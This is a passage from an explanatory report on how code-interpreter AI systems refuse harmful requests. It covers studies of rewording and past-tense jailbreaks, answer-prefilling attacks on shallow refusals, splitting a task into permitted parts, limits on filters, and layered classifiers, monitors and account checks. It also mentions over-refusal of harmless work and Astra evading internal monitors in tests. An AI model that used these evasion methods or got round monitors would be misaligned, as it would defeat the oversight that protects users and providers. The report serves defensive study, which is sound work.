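A success means the operation took effect in the container. The success and refusal rates don't add up to 100% because some attempts failed without a refusal. For user messages, 24.0% of attempts with code failed this way, compared with 13.8% of attempts with descriptions. The success rate was 21.4 percentage points higher for descriptions than for code, but fewer refusals account for only 11.2 points of that difference. The other 10.2 points come from fewer failures without a refusal.

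Descriptions may have an advantage partly because they are more detailed than short instructions, which gives a weak model more guidance and makes it more likely to produce working code. Ba and colleagues also added wording meant to encourage compliance, and this wording differed between text and code. The effect of the request's form alone could therefore be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

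The difference in refusals also appears to come from only one of the two interpreters. With user messages, OpenCodeInterpreter's models refused about 37.5% of requests in code and 14.6% of descriptions. Each interpreter ran three of the six models, so the overall averages imply that Open Interpreter's models refused roughly 6% of requests in code and 7% of descriptions.

OpenCodeInterpreter scans a program's syntax for forbidden operations before running it, and Open Interpreter has no such filter. Ba and colleagues think the filter catches code copied from a request more easily than code the model writes from a description. If so, many of the refusals in their table came from the filter's fixed list of patterns rather than from the model, which would fit the weakness of command denylists. However, the two interpreters ran different models, so the models' training may also have contributed.

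Some models departed from the general pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out 90.0% of the harmful requests that users supplied as code, a higher rate than for any other form of request. GPT-5-mini refused code less often than plain instructions. Ba and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the harmful code safe instead of refusing it.

RMCBench, which tested requests for malicious code rather than risky operations, found the opposite pattern, with far fewer refusals when a request supplied code. The form of a request can therefore change the refusal rate by several percentage points or more, but whether models refuse code or ordinary language more often depends on the task and the system.

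### How much the interpreter's design changed

Ba and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in both interpreters with plain instructions. This comparison shows the effect of the surrounding software more clearly because the model is the same. In addition to its syntax filter, OpenCodeInterpreter has an isolated environment and cleans program output. Open Interpreter gives the model direct access to a command line and relies on the model to refuse.

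| Route of the harmful request | Success in Open Interpreter | Success in OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Tool output | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Invented conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Altered system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

OpenCodeInterpreter did worse on two of the four routes, and the average fell by only 3.2 percentage points, although Ba and colleagues emphasise the 20.2-point drop for invented histories. For user messages, where rewording matters, the drop was 5.5 points. The same model's average refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 12.4%, which again suggests that the software around a model can produce results that look like trained refusals.

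The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of interpreter. Harmful operations had an average success rate of 48.0% with GPT-5-mini in Open Interpreter, the lowest of all the combinations, even though that interpreter had fewer protections. With GPT-4o in the same interpreter, the rate was 69.3%. This suggests that training can considerably reduce the number of harmful operations, but almost half still succeeded with the best model tested.

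These rates do not transfer directly to ChatGPT or Claude, because the CIBER agents had real system privileges inside their containers. Hosted containers usually withhold such privileges, so some of the same operations would fail there even if the model agreed to them. The low refusal rates are therefore more relevant to hosted interpreters than the high success rates, though none of the tested models is from 2026.

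### Changes of framing outside code

Rewording can also change whether a model refuses a request for text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that when harmful requests were put in the past tense, leading models often answered ones they would otherwise refuse. The models they tested are now at least two years old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their safety training, so the result can't be used as an estimate for current models.

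*DeflectBench* (2026) offers newer evidence about framing, though it tests neither the past tense nor code. It uses 15 prompt templates to test whether models will write fallacious arguments. One task is to attack an opponent personally instead of answering their claim. With one direct wording, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 96.5% of these requests and GPT-5.5 refused 89.5%. With another framing that requested the same kind of fallacy, neither model refused any, and nearly all of the answers contained a fallacy.

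In the test, two models from 2026 still went from refusing almost everything to refusing nothing when the framing changed. But the harm involved is small, and a provider may have put much less effort into refusals of unfair debating tactics than into refusals of malware. A model may also reasonably treat one framing as more legitimate than the other.

The refusals were also specific to one fallacy. In the same direct wording, Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.5% of requests for a red herring, an argument that distracts from the subject, and GPT-5.5 refused 5.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused no requests for personal attacks in either framing. A test of those two models alone would have found no effect of rewording, because rewording can't reduce refusals in a model that never refuses. CIRCLE found little effect for the same reason.

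### Repeated attempts

Even a low compliance rate can become a high one if a user keeps trying. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that a model refuses all 20 attempts is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. The table shows how this chance changes with the success rate per attempt.

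| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The same arithmetic helps users with harmless requests. Some of the mistaken refusals reported on OpenAI's forum appeared only once in ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a user who tried twice would be refused both times in only 1% of cases. But a user who takes the first refusal to mean that the tool can't do the task may not try again, and so may never learn that it can.

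Real attempts are not independent. Within a conversation, an earlier refusal stays in the model's context and can influence its next answer. Starting a new conversation removes that influence, but the model is the same, so it will probably refuse again if it firmly refused the first time. Users also learn from failed attempts and can reword their requests accordingly, which may raise their chances of success.

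Differences between requests have a large effect as well. A compliance rate of 5% is an average over all the requests in a test, and very different patterns can lie behind it:

- If every request has a 5% chance per attempt, 64% of requests succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts.
- If half of the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none, 44% succeed.
- If one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, only 5% succeed, however often the user tries.

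Applying a test's average success rate to every request tends to overestimate the effect of repetition. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, GPT-4o complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests in their original wording and with 57% after one past-tense rewording. If the reworded attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success for every request, more than 98% of the requests would have succeeded within five attempts and practically all within 20. Instead, 88% succeeded within 20, and for many of the models tested the rate began to level off after about ten. The remaining requests failed even though each attempt used a newly generated rewording.

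OpenAI's hired attackers had similar results against the trained version of GPT-5-Mini. They succeeded in about 0.4% of attempts and averaged 52 attempts per task, so the formula predicts success in about 19% of tasks, but the actual figure was 11.7%. Some of the gap arose because the number of attempts differed between tasks, and successes probably also clustered in tasks where the model was weak. The attackers could adapt to the model's answers, but in this case their ability to learn from failure did not outweigh the differences between tasks.

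Repeated attempts also compound measurement errors. If a judge model mislabels 2% of refusals as compliance, independently each time, a request that the tested model refused all 20 times has a 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% chance of counting as a success. A judge that is accurate enough for a single-attempt test can therefore be quite misleading in a test with many attempts.

The measured success rate in the past-tense test depended on the judge. For GPT-4o, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, but on the same requests it was 65% with a Llama 3 model and 73% with a simple set of rules. All three rates are far above the 1% to 13% that the judges found for direct requests, so rewording had a real effect on GPT-4o, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

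## Why rewording works, and how far training can prevent it

A model may refuse a request and then answer a reworded version for several reasons. Its training examples may have covered only some wordings, or the training may have changed little beyond the first words of its answers. The purpose of the request may not appear in the text, or the user may have divided a forbidden task into permitted parts. Better training helps considerably with the first two problems but much less with the last two.

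### Wordings that the training examples miss

The pattern that a model learns from examples of refusals may include features of the wording that have nothing to do with harm.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusals spread beyond the training examples. They fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful part of each request. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before the fine-tuning and 100% afterwards. It still refused 71.4% of them when the training also included ordinary harmless requests.

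GPT-4o also rewrote the harmless versions in three steps, each less similar to the original. The refusal rate of the model trained on the mixed data fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%, so refusal depended partly on how closely a request resembled the training text. Because the test requests were all harmless, the experiment does not directly show that harmful requests in unfamiliar wordings succeed. But the same dependence would make the model less likely to refuse those requests too, which fits with GPT-4o complying much more often with past-tense requests.

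Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests on one subject can make it refuse less often on others. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes training a model to give psychologically informed refusals. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B complied with almost no harmful requests in one test, although 37 of that test's 440 basic prompts also appeared in the training data. It refused only 17.0% of 200 unsafe requests from a different test, down from 59.0% before the training.

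In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on answers with a stock refusal sentence before the explanation refused more harmless requests than models trained on the explanation alone. Using 15 different refusal sentences reduced the problem but did not remove it. This may be because a model can learn to produce a refusal sentence in response to superficial cues, whereas an explanation has to fit the request.

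### Refusals that depend on the first words

Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a small Llama 2 model with refusal training began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then tested how much these openings matter. The base versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which have no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with a refusal phrase and let the model continue, the rates fell to as low as 2.1% and 1.0%. Changing only the opening therefore made a base model look almost as safe as one trained to refuse.

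To find out whether refusal training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

*p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the trained model's and the base model's probabilities that the next token is *v*. *D* is zero if the two models agree. If the trained model starts a refusal with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.10, and all other openings count as a single alternative, *D* is about 2.2. In the experiment, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so training had changed the start of the answer most.

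The probability of a whole harmful answer shows why this is a weakness:

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*h*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*h*₂ … *h*ₙ | *x*, *h*₁)

Here *x* is the request and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose training lowers the probability of the first token from 80% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that first token, at 90%. The probability of the whole answer then falls from 72% to 0.09%. But if something makes the model begin with *h*₁, it will still finish the harmful answer 90% of the time. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of harmful answers, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than 50%.

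Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example answers don't normally write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely affects what it would write after one.

Qi and colleagues did not test ordinary rewording, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect. But rewording can also change the most likely opening of an answer, and if a refusal depends mainly on the opening, a small change there can have a large effect on the rest. The explanation may fit newer reasoning models less well, because they write a chain of thought before they answer.

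### Purposes missing from the text

A request to encrypt a folder may contain no sign of whether the user owns the files. If an honest user and an extortionist send exactly the same text, the model refuses both with the same probability *r*. For such requests:

compliance rate + false refusal rate = (1 − *r*) + *r* = 1

A model that refuses 90% of the time stops 90% of the extortionists' attempts and 90% of the backups. Training can change the refusal rate *r*, but the percentage of extortion attempts allowed and the percentage of backups refused will always add up to 100% unless the model receives more information.

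When a request does include a purpose, the model has no way to check it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, introduced differently. All three refused one and carried out the other. The researchers, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, conclude that a request does not reliably reveal its author's intent.

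They propose judging the technical content instead. They would weigh how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could cause, how much expertise the work requires, how much it would benefit defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A model trained on such a policy should be more consistent, since changing how a request is introduced does not change the actions it involves. But it would treat the system's owner and an intruder alike, so the provider still has to decide whose requests to refuse.

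Experts also find these cases hard to judge. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three experts reviewed 300 cybersecurity requests and kept 150, split equally between harmless, ambiguous and high-risk. They had to discuss borderline cases because the answer often depended on missing details about authorisation rather than a mechanical rule. Training labels for such requests will therefore be partly arbitrary. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that making models more resistant to evasive wording does not solve this, because the right decision depends on who is asking and why.

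### Tasks divided into permitted parts

A harmful program can consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user could request these functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Each answer would comply with the policy, so a model could apply it perfectly and still contribute to the harmful program.

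Training the model to refuse the individual parts of a program would block the many people who need them for legitimate work. Refusing only the complete program still hinders people who don't know how the parts fit together, because dividing a task takes some of that knowledge. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has the same gap because it evaluates one request at a time, and they recommend adding controls that consider several requests together.

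### The argument from Rice's theorem

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that some rules about programs are impossible to enforce perfectly, however good the filter. Their argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. It builds on Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For a rule against deleting a certain file, the reasoning goes as follows:

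1. Suppose a perfect checker could read any program and determine whether it would ever delete the file.
2. Take any program P. Write a second program, Q, that first runs P without letting it affect any files, and then deletes the file.
3. Q deletes the file if P eventually stops. If P runs for ever, Q never reaches the deletion.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since no procedure can determine this for every program, the perfect checker cannot exist.

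Rice's theorem extends this conclusion to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain command. Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to language models because the models' inputs and outputs can include programs. If a provider defines malware by what it does, no filter can correctly classify every program.

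Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that tests even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, no such number exists. To certify the program as safe, a checker would therefore have to prove the conjecture.

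Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, generalise the argument. They assume that a model can output every possible finite text. A filter can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. The same limit applies when the filter is a language model, so it should also apply to a model that judges its own code before answering.

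### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever on a machine with unlimited memory. Containers limit both time and memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers. If a container stops all code after 30 seconds, as Google's older service does, the provider can run a program for 30 seconds in a copy of the container to see whether it deletes a file.

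A check that only reads the code cannot be both always right and much faster than running it. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is wrong. A provider that needs certainty might as well run the code in a sandbox and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues show that this kind of monitoring can be perfect if the provider can list the harmful actions, observe every action and stop the harmful ones in time.

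The proof does not help when the harm comes from giving the user the program. The monitor then has to judge the program's text before delivering it, which brings back the original problem.

An undecidable problem can also be easy in most cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested, running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2%, running it for 32 steps missed 0.2%, and running it for 128 or more missed none. The test excluded programs whose behaviour could not be determined, and random programs are a poor model of what users request. Still, the result suggests that hard cases are rare unless someone creates them deliberately.

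Another option is to refuse any program whose safety is uncertain. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable rule, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Those outputs could still be a tiny share of the ones that occur in practice. In principle, a filter could allow only a long list of approved outputs and rarely inconvenience anyone, provided the list was compiled correctly.

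Rice's theorem does not explain why rewording works in most tests. Putting a request for text in the past tense does not create an undecidable question about a program. In the encryption example, an expert can see exactly what the code does, but even a perfect analysis of the program could not show whether the files' owner agreed.

### Other impossibility results

Glukhov and colleagues give a second theorem, which covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can accurately encode its answer in any way the user specifies, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the user can decode it. Any text might then be an encoded forbidden text, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing. This standard is extremely strict because it treats a possible violation as an actual one. A provider could instead reject unreadable outputs and accept the loss of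 some legitimate ones.

Later results also depend heavily on their assumptions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The paper constructs a model that can solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt and follow the instructions inside. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish such a prompt from a harmless one.

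Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful outputs can escape even a filter with more computing time than the model. The proof uses a specially constructed model and a specially constructed definition of harm. They concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, but note that weaknesses once considered artificial have later led to real attacks on other software. Their theorems concern filters without access to the model's internal workings. They conclude that judgement has to be part of the model itself. This conclusion supports training models to refuse, but does not prove that such training will succeed.

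*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) examines training that changes the probabilities of answers without making any answer impossible. Harmful answers therefore remain possible, but if training reduces their probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the remaining risk may not matter. In the paper's experiments, harmful outputs became less common as filters were allowed more queries, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a permanent minimum, because outputs were counted as harmful if they contained listed keywords, which can also appear in harmless answers.

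*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that a model cannot exactly meet one requirement for harmful inputs and a different one for harmless inputs. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour follows real-analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine their values throughout a connected region. A model that exactly met the harmful-input requirement would therefore follow it for harmless inputs too. Providers do not need an exact match, however, and an analytic function can come very close to different targets in separate regions.

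None of these results gives a failure rate for a deployed model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is more cautious than its title, stating that the computational limits make a general procedure for certifying models unlikely but do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

### How much better training helps

Since refusal training mainly affects the start of an answer, Qi and colleagues tried to extend its effect further into the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then changes to a refusal, along with harmless requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often three kinds of attack produced a harmful answer before and after this training. Where it gives two figures, the researchers used two sets of requests.

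| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% to 57.0% | 2.8% to 4.5% |
| Adding text optimised by a computer to the request | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Changing the settings for random text generation | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The training examples resembled only the first attack, so the improvements against the other two are good evidence that the training generalised. The training had little effect on ordinary answers, which graders preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But attacks using optimised text still succeeded in almost a fifth of cases.

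*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from presenting training examples in stages. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard training on preferred and rejected answers, and the suppression continued well beyond the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful answers more clearly the longer they continue. A model can therefore contain information about harm that its ordinary refusals do not use.

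Adversarial training also improves resistance to messages written by people. OpenAI's hierarchy training cut the success rate of hired attackers against GPT-5-Mini by about two-thirds. The attackers wrote their own messages, so this tests unfamiliar wordings more realistically than a fixed list of prompts does. However, they were trying to make the model break rules in its system prompt, so the result may not carry over to requests for malicious code.

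A model with a high refusal rate may still be unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Xue and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the harmless examples that accompany refusal training. One used about 22,000 general requests, and the other used 248 requests made by removing the harmful parts of the harmful training requests. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model.

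| Training | Harmful requests answered, three tests | Database tasks refused | School maths problems refused | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% to 85.7% | 0.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| With general harmless requests | 0% to 1.4% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 99.85% |
| With matched harmless requests | 2.1% to 8.0% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

With general examples, the model refused nearly all harmful requests but was useless for database work. With matched examples, it answered slightly more of the harmful requests but could do most ordinary tasks again, a much better result for a code interpreter. It still refused most borderline requests. The researchers detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so an unhelpful answer without such a phrase counted as compliance.

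Training a model to reason about a written policy should further reduce its dependence on wording but does not eliminate that dependence, as o3's inconsistent answers about pyrotechnics showed. Reasoning can also weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, some models generated reasoning that led them to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing, even when the requests contained no deceptive wording. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training largely corrected this.

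Training on safe completions should help more when a user disguises the request but still needs the same dangerous details, because an answer that contains those details should get a low safety score however the user words the request. However, OpenAI's controlled comparison of this method measured overall safety, not the effect of rewording.

These improvements make models refuse harmful requests more often, but to block such requests reliably, models would have to refuse them even in wordings that nobody has tested. A perfect test score cannot prove that they will, because a test covers only some wordings, and users can search for others that the training missed.

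## Classifiers, account checks and monitoring around the model

Providers add safeguards outside the model because users can search for wordings that refusal training missed. Classifiers check individual requests and answers, monitoring looks for patterns across many of them, and account checks establish who the user is. These safeguards have to catch harmful requests that the model accepts, because the container's limits on network access and resources are the same whatever the code is for.

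### From a score to a decision

A classifier is often a fine-tuned language model itself, but it only sorts material and doesn't answer the user. In a hosted code interpreter, it can work like this:

1. The classifier reads the user's request, the code the model has written, or the code's output. Some classifiers instead read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.
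2. It produces a score, such as a probability between 0 and 1 that the material is harmful.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the provider has chosen.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system blocks the exchange, warns the user, switches to a less capable model, or sends the material to another model or a person for review.

Suppose a classifier scores a request for a chart at 0.01, a request to encrypt a folder at 0.3, and a request for ransomware at 0.97. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the ransomware request, while a threshold of 0.2 also blocks the encryption request, which may be for a backup.

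If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Blocking material with score *s* has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*F*, where *F* is the cost of blocking something harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of *sM*, where *M* is the cost of missing something harmful. The two are equal at the threshold:

*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1, and the encryption request is blocked. A more capable model can do more damage when misused, which raises *M* and justifies a lower threshold. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's increased cyber capabilities as the reason for its wider safety margin.

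A classifier's error rate also depends on what it checks. Wan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on harmless requests that looked suspicious. It caused false refusals for 2% of them when it checked only the model's answers, but for 10% when it also checked the requests. A suspicious request can have a harmless answer, so checking only the answers usually causes fewer false refusals. In a code interpreter, however, the final answer comes after the code has run, so a classifier meant to prevent damage has to check the code before it runs.

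### Llama Guard 3 and the interpreter test

In 2024, Wan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 405B on Bhatt and colleagues' prompts for misusing a code interpreter. Without a classifier, the model produced malicious code for 1% of the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, with OpenAI's own safeguards, did so for 0.8%. When the researchers added the Llama Guard 3 classifier to Llama 3, its rate fell to zero.

If the test used all 500 of the original prompts, the two models complied with five and four, so the difference between them means little. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the classifier is perfect, because a system that lets through 0.6% of such requests would still stop all 500 in about 5% of tests. Meta had also trained Llama Guard 3 specifically to detect interpreter misuse, and the test sent each prompt only once, without adapting it. Wan and colleagues expected real attackers to still find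 ways past both the model and the classifier, and they considered a secure sandbox and usage monitoring essential.

The paper's summary gives a higher range of 1% to 26% for Llama 3, but that range also covers a separate test of requests for help with cyberattacks. In that test, Llama Guard 3 reduced the compliance rate by only 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B model.

### Refusals as a warning signal

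Wan and colleagues argue that refusals are useful even if they sometimes fail, because they slow attackers down and can alert a security team. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. That leaves about 99 refusals in the provider's records, so a persistent attacker is easier to notice.

A single refusal is weak evidence of bad intent, but several from one account are much stronger. Suppose a provider has a million accounts. Attackers hold 1,000 of them and have 95% of their requests refused. People doing legitimate security work hold 10,000 and have 30% refused, and everyone else has 2% refused. If refusals are independent within each group, these are the expected numbers of accounts whose first requests are all refused:

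| Refusals in a row | Attackers | Security workers | Everyone else | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 3,000 | 19,780 | 4% |
| 2 | 903 | 900 | 396 | 41% |
| 3 | 857 | 270 | 8 | 76% |

Almost no ordinary users are refused three times, but nearly a quarter of the accounts that are belong to security workers. If a provider banned all these accounts, it would mostly ban attackers, but nearly all the mistaken bans would affect security workers.

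OpenAI responds to such signals in stages. Accounts that reach a certain risk level get a deeper automated review, and some also get a manual one. The company may then monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". Developers can tag requests with an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole application.

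### When two layers miss the same requests

A harmful request gets through two layers only if the model complies with it and the classifier misses it:

share that passes = *c* × *m*

Here *c* is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and *m* is the share of those that the classifier misses. If the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the classifier independently misses 10%, 1% pass both. If the classifier instead misses half of the requests the model complies with, 5% pass both.

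The classifier can have the same overall miss rate in both cases. The table shows how 1,000 harmful requests might divide:

| | Missed among the 900 the model refuses | Missed among the 100 the model accepts | Classifier's overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Overlapping errors | 50 | 50 | 10% |

The classifier's misses do no harm on requests that the model refuses, so its performance matters on the requests that the model accepts. A provider can measure this only by testing the model and classifier together. Multiplying their separate error rates would make the second system look five times as safe as it is.

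The model and a classifier are likely to make some of the same mistakes, since wording that makes a harmful request look innocent to one can have the same effect on the other. In the test of help with cyberattacks, Llama Guard 3 missed almost half of the requests that the Llama models accepted. The second model that OpenAI added to check GPT-5-Mini's responses failed to stop about 61% of the hired attackers' successful attacks. The figures are hard to compare because those attackers could keep trying, but neither result is close to the tenfold reduction in the first row of the table.

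Providers can reduce the overlap by training the layers on different data or giving them different information. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". A classifier that reads activations, or one that sees a whole series of conversations, may also detect something that doesn't show in the model's reply to a single message.

Adding a layer also adds false alarms. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 1% of the rest, together they stop 2.98% of harmless requests (1 − 0.98 × 0.99).

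### The classifiers around Astra and Fable 5.1

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. About 0.85% of all the requests would get through if those safeguards missed a tenth of what reached them, and about 4.3% if they missed half.

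OpenAI scans all conversations with a fast classifier that detects whether they concern cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. It sends those that do to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk content. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's activations as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a further check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI must train a separate classifier for each.

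OpenAI added another monitor for Astra's tool use, including running code. It checks the model's chain of thought and actions for things the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data. It can pause or end a session, but it runs alongside the model rather than approving each step, so damage may occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

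Anthropic also checks requests in two stages. A small classifier reads the activations for all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a larger classifier. Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, blocked requests to Fable 5.1 go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifiers intervened in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capabilities, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tasks.

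Fable 5.1's classifiers allow searches for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block them in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work with. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

Neither company's tests show how often these classifiers are wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI chose difficult examples for its tests. Anthropic's classifiers got the maximum score on its collection of harmful examples, and blocked defensive programming work less often than Fable 5's but more often than Opus 5's. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to another model. The remaining sessions could include both harmful and harmless requests, so this figure doesn't give a false alarm rate, and security workers probably trigger the classifiers far more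 often than other users.

OpenAI publishes outside results for biology that show a trade-off between refusing prohibited requests and allowing harmless ones. The nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%.

Outside testers had little success against either company's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from it alone, although its answers contributed to four that the testers completed with another model. An automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new ones,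 which it then addressed. The testers worked under contract or in collaboration with the companies. OpenAI expects that some widely reusable jailbreaks will always exist.

### What an account check adds

When an honest user and a criminal send the same words, the rate at which the system complies with the criminal and the rate at which it wrongly refuses the honest user add up to 100%. A better classifier can't change that. An account check provides information from outside the text, so the system can treat the two users differently.

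Suppose the system refuses a share *r*ᵤ of these requests from unverified accounts and a smaller share *r*ᵥ from verified ones. If *a* is the share of honest requests that come from verified accounts and *b* is the corresponding share of malicious requests, then:

compliance rate + false refusal rate = 1 − (*a* − *b*)(*r*ᵤ − *r*ᵥ)

For example, suppose that 60% of honest requests and 2% of malicious ones come from verified accounts, and that the system refuses no requests from verified accounts and 90% of the rest. Compared with refusing 90% of all requests, this raises the compliance rate slightly, from 10% to 11.8%, but lowers the false refusal rate from 90% to 36%. The benefit depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. The check achieves nothing if criminals pass it as easily as honest users do, or if hardly any honest users apply.

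In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed far more security tasks with Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders, than without it. Its completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that asked it to demonstrate how a security flaw could be exploited, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on tasks that simulate an attack to test an organisation's defences. Daybreak Blue does not remove all restrictions, since Astra still completed only 3.5% of more advanced requests in a separate test.

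An account check establishes facts about a person or organisation, not about each request. It can show that a user works for a registered security firm, but not that the firm's client owns a particular folder. OpenAI's threat analysis therefore includes stolen accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work, and the company continues to monitor approved users.

### How the access programmes check users

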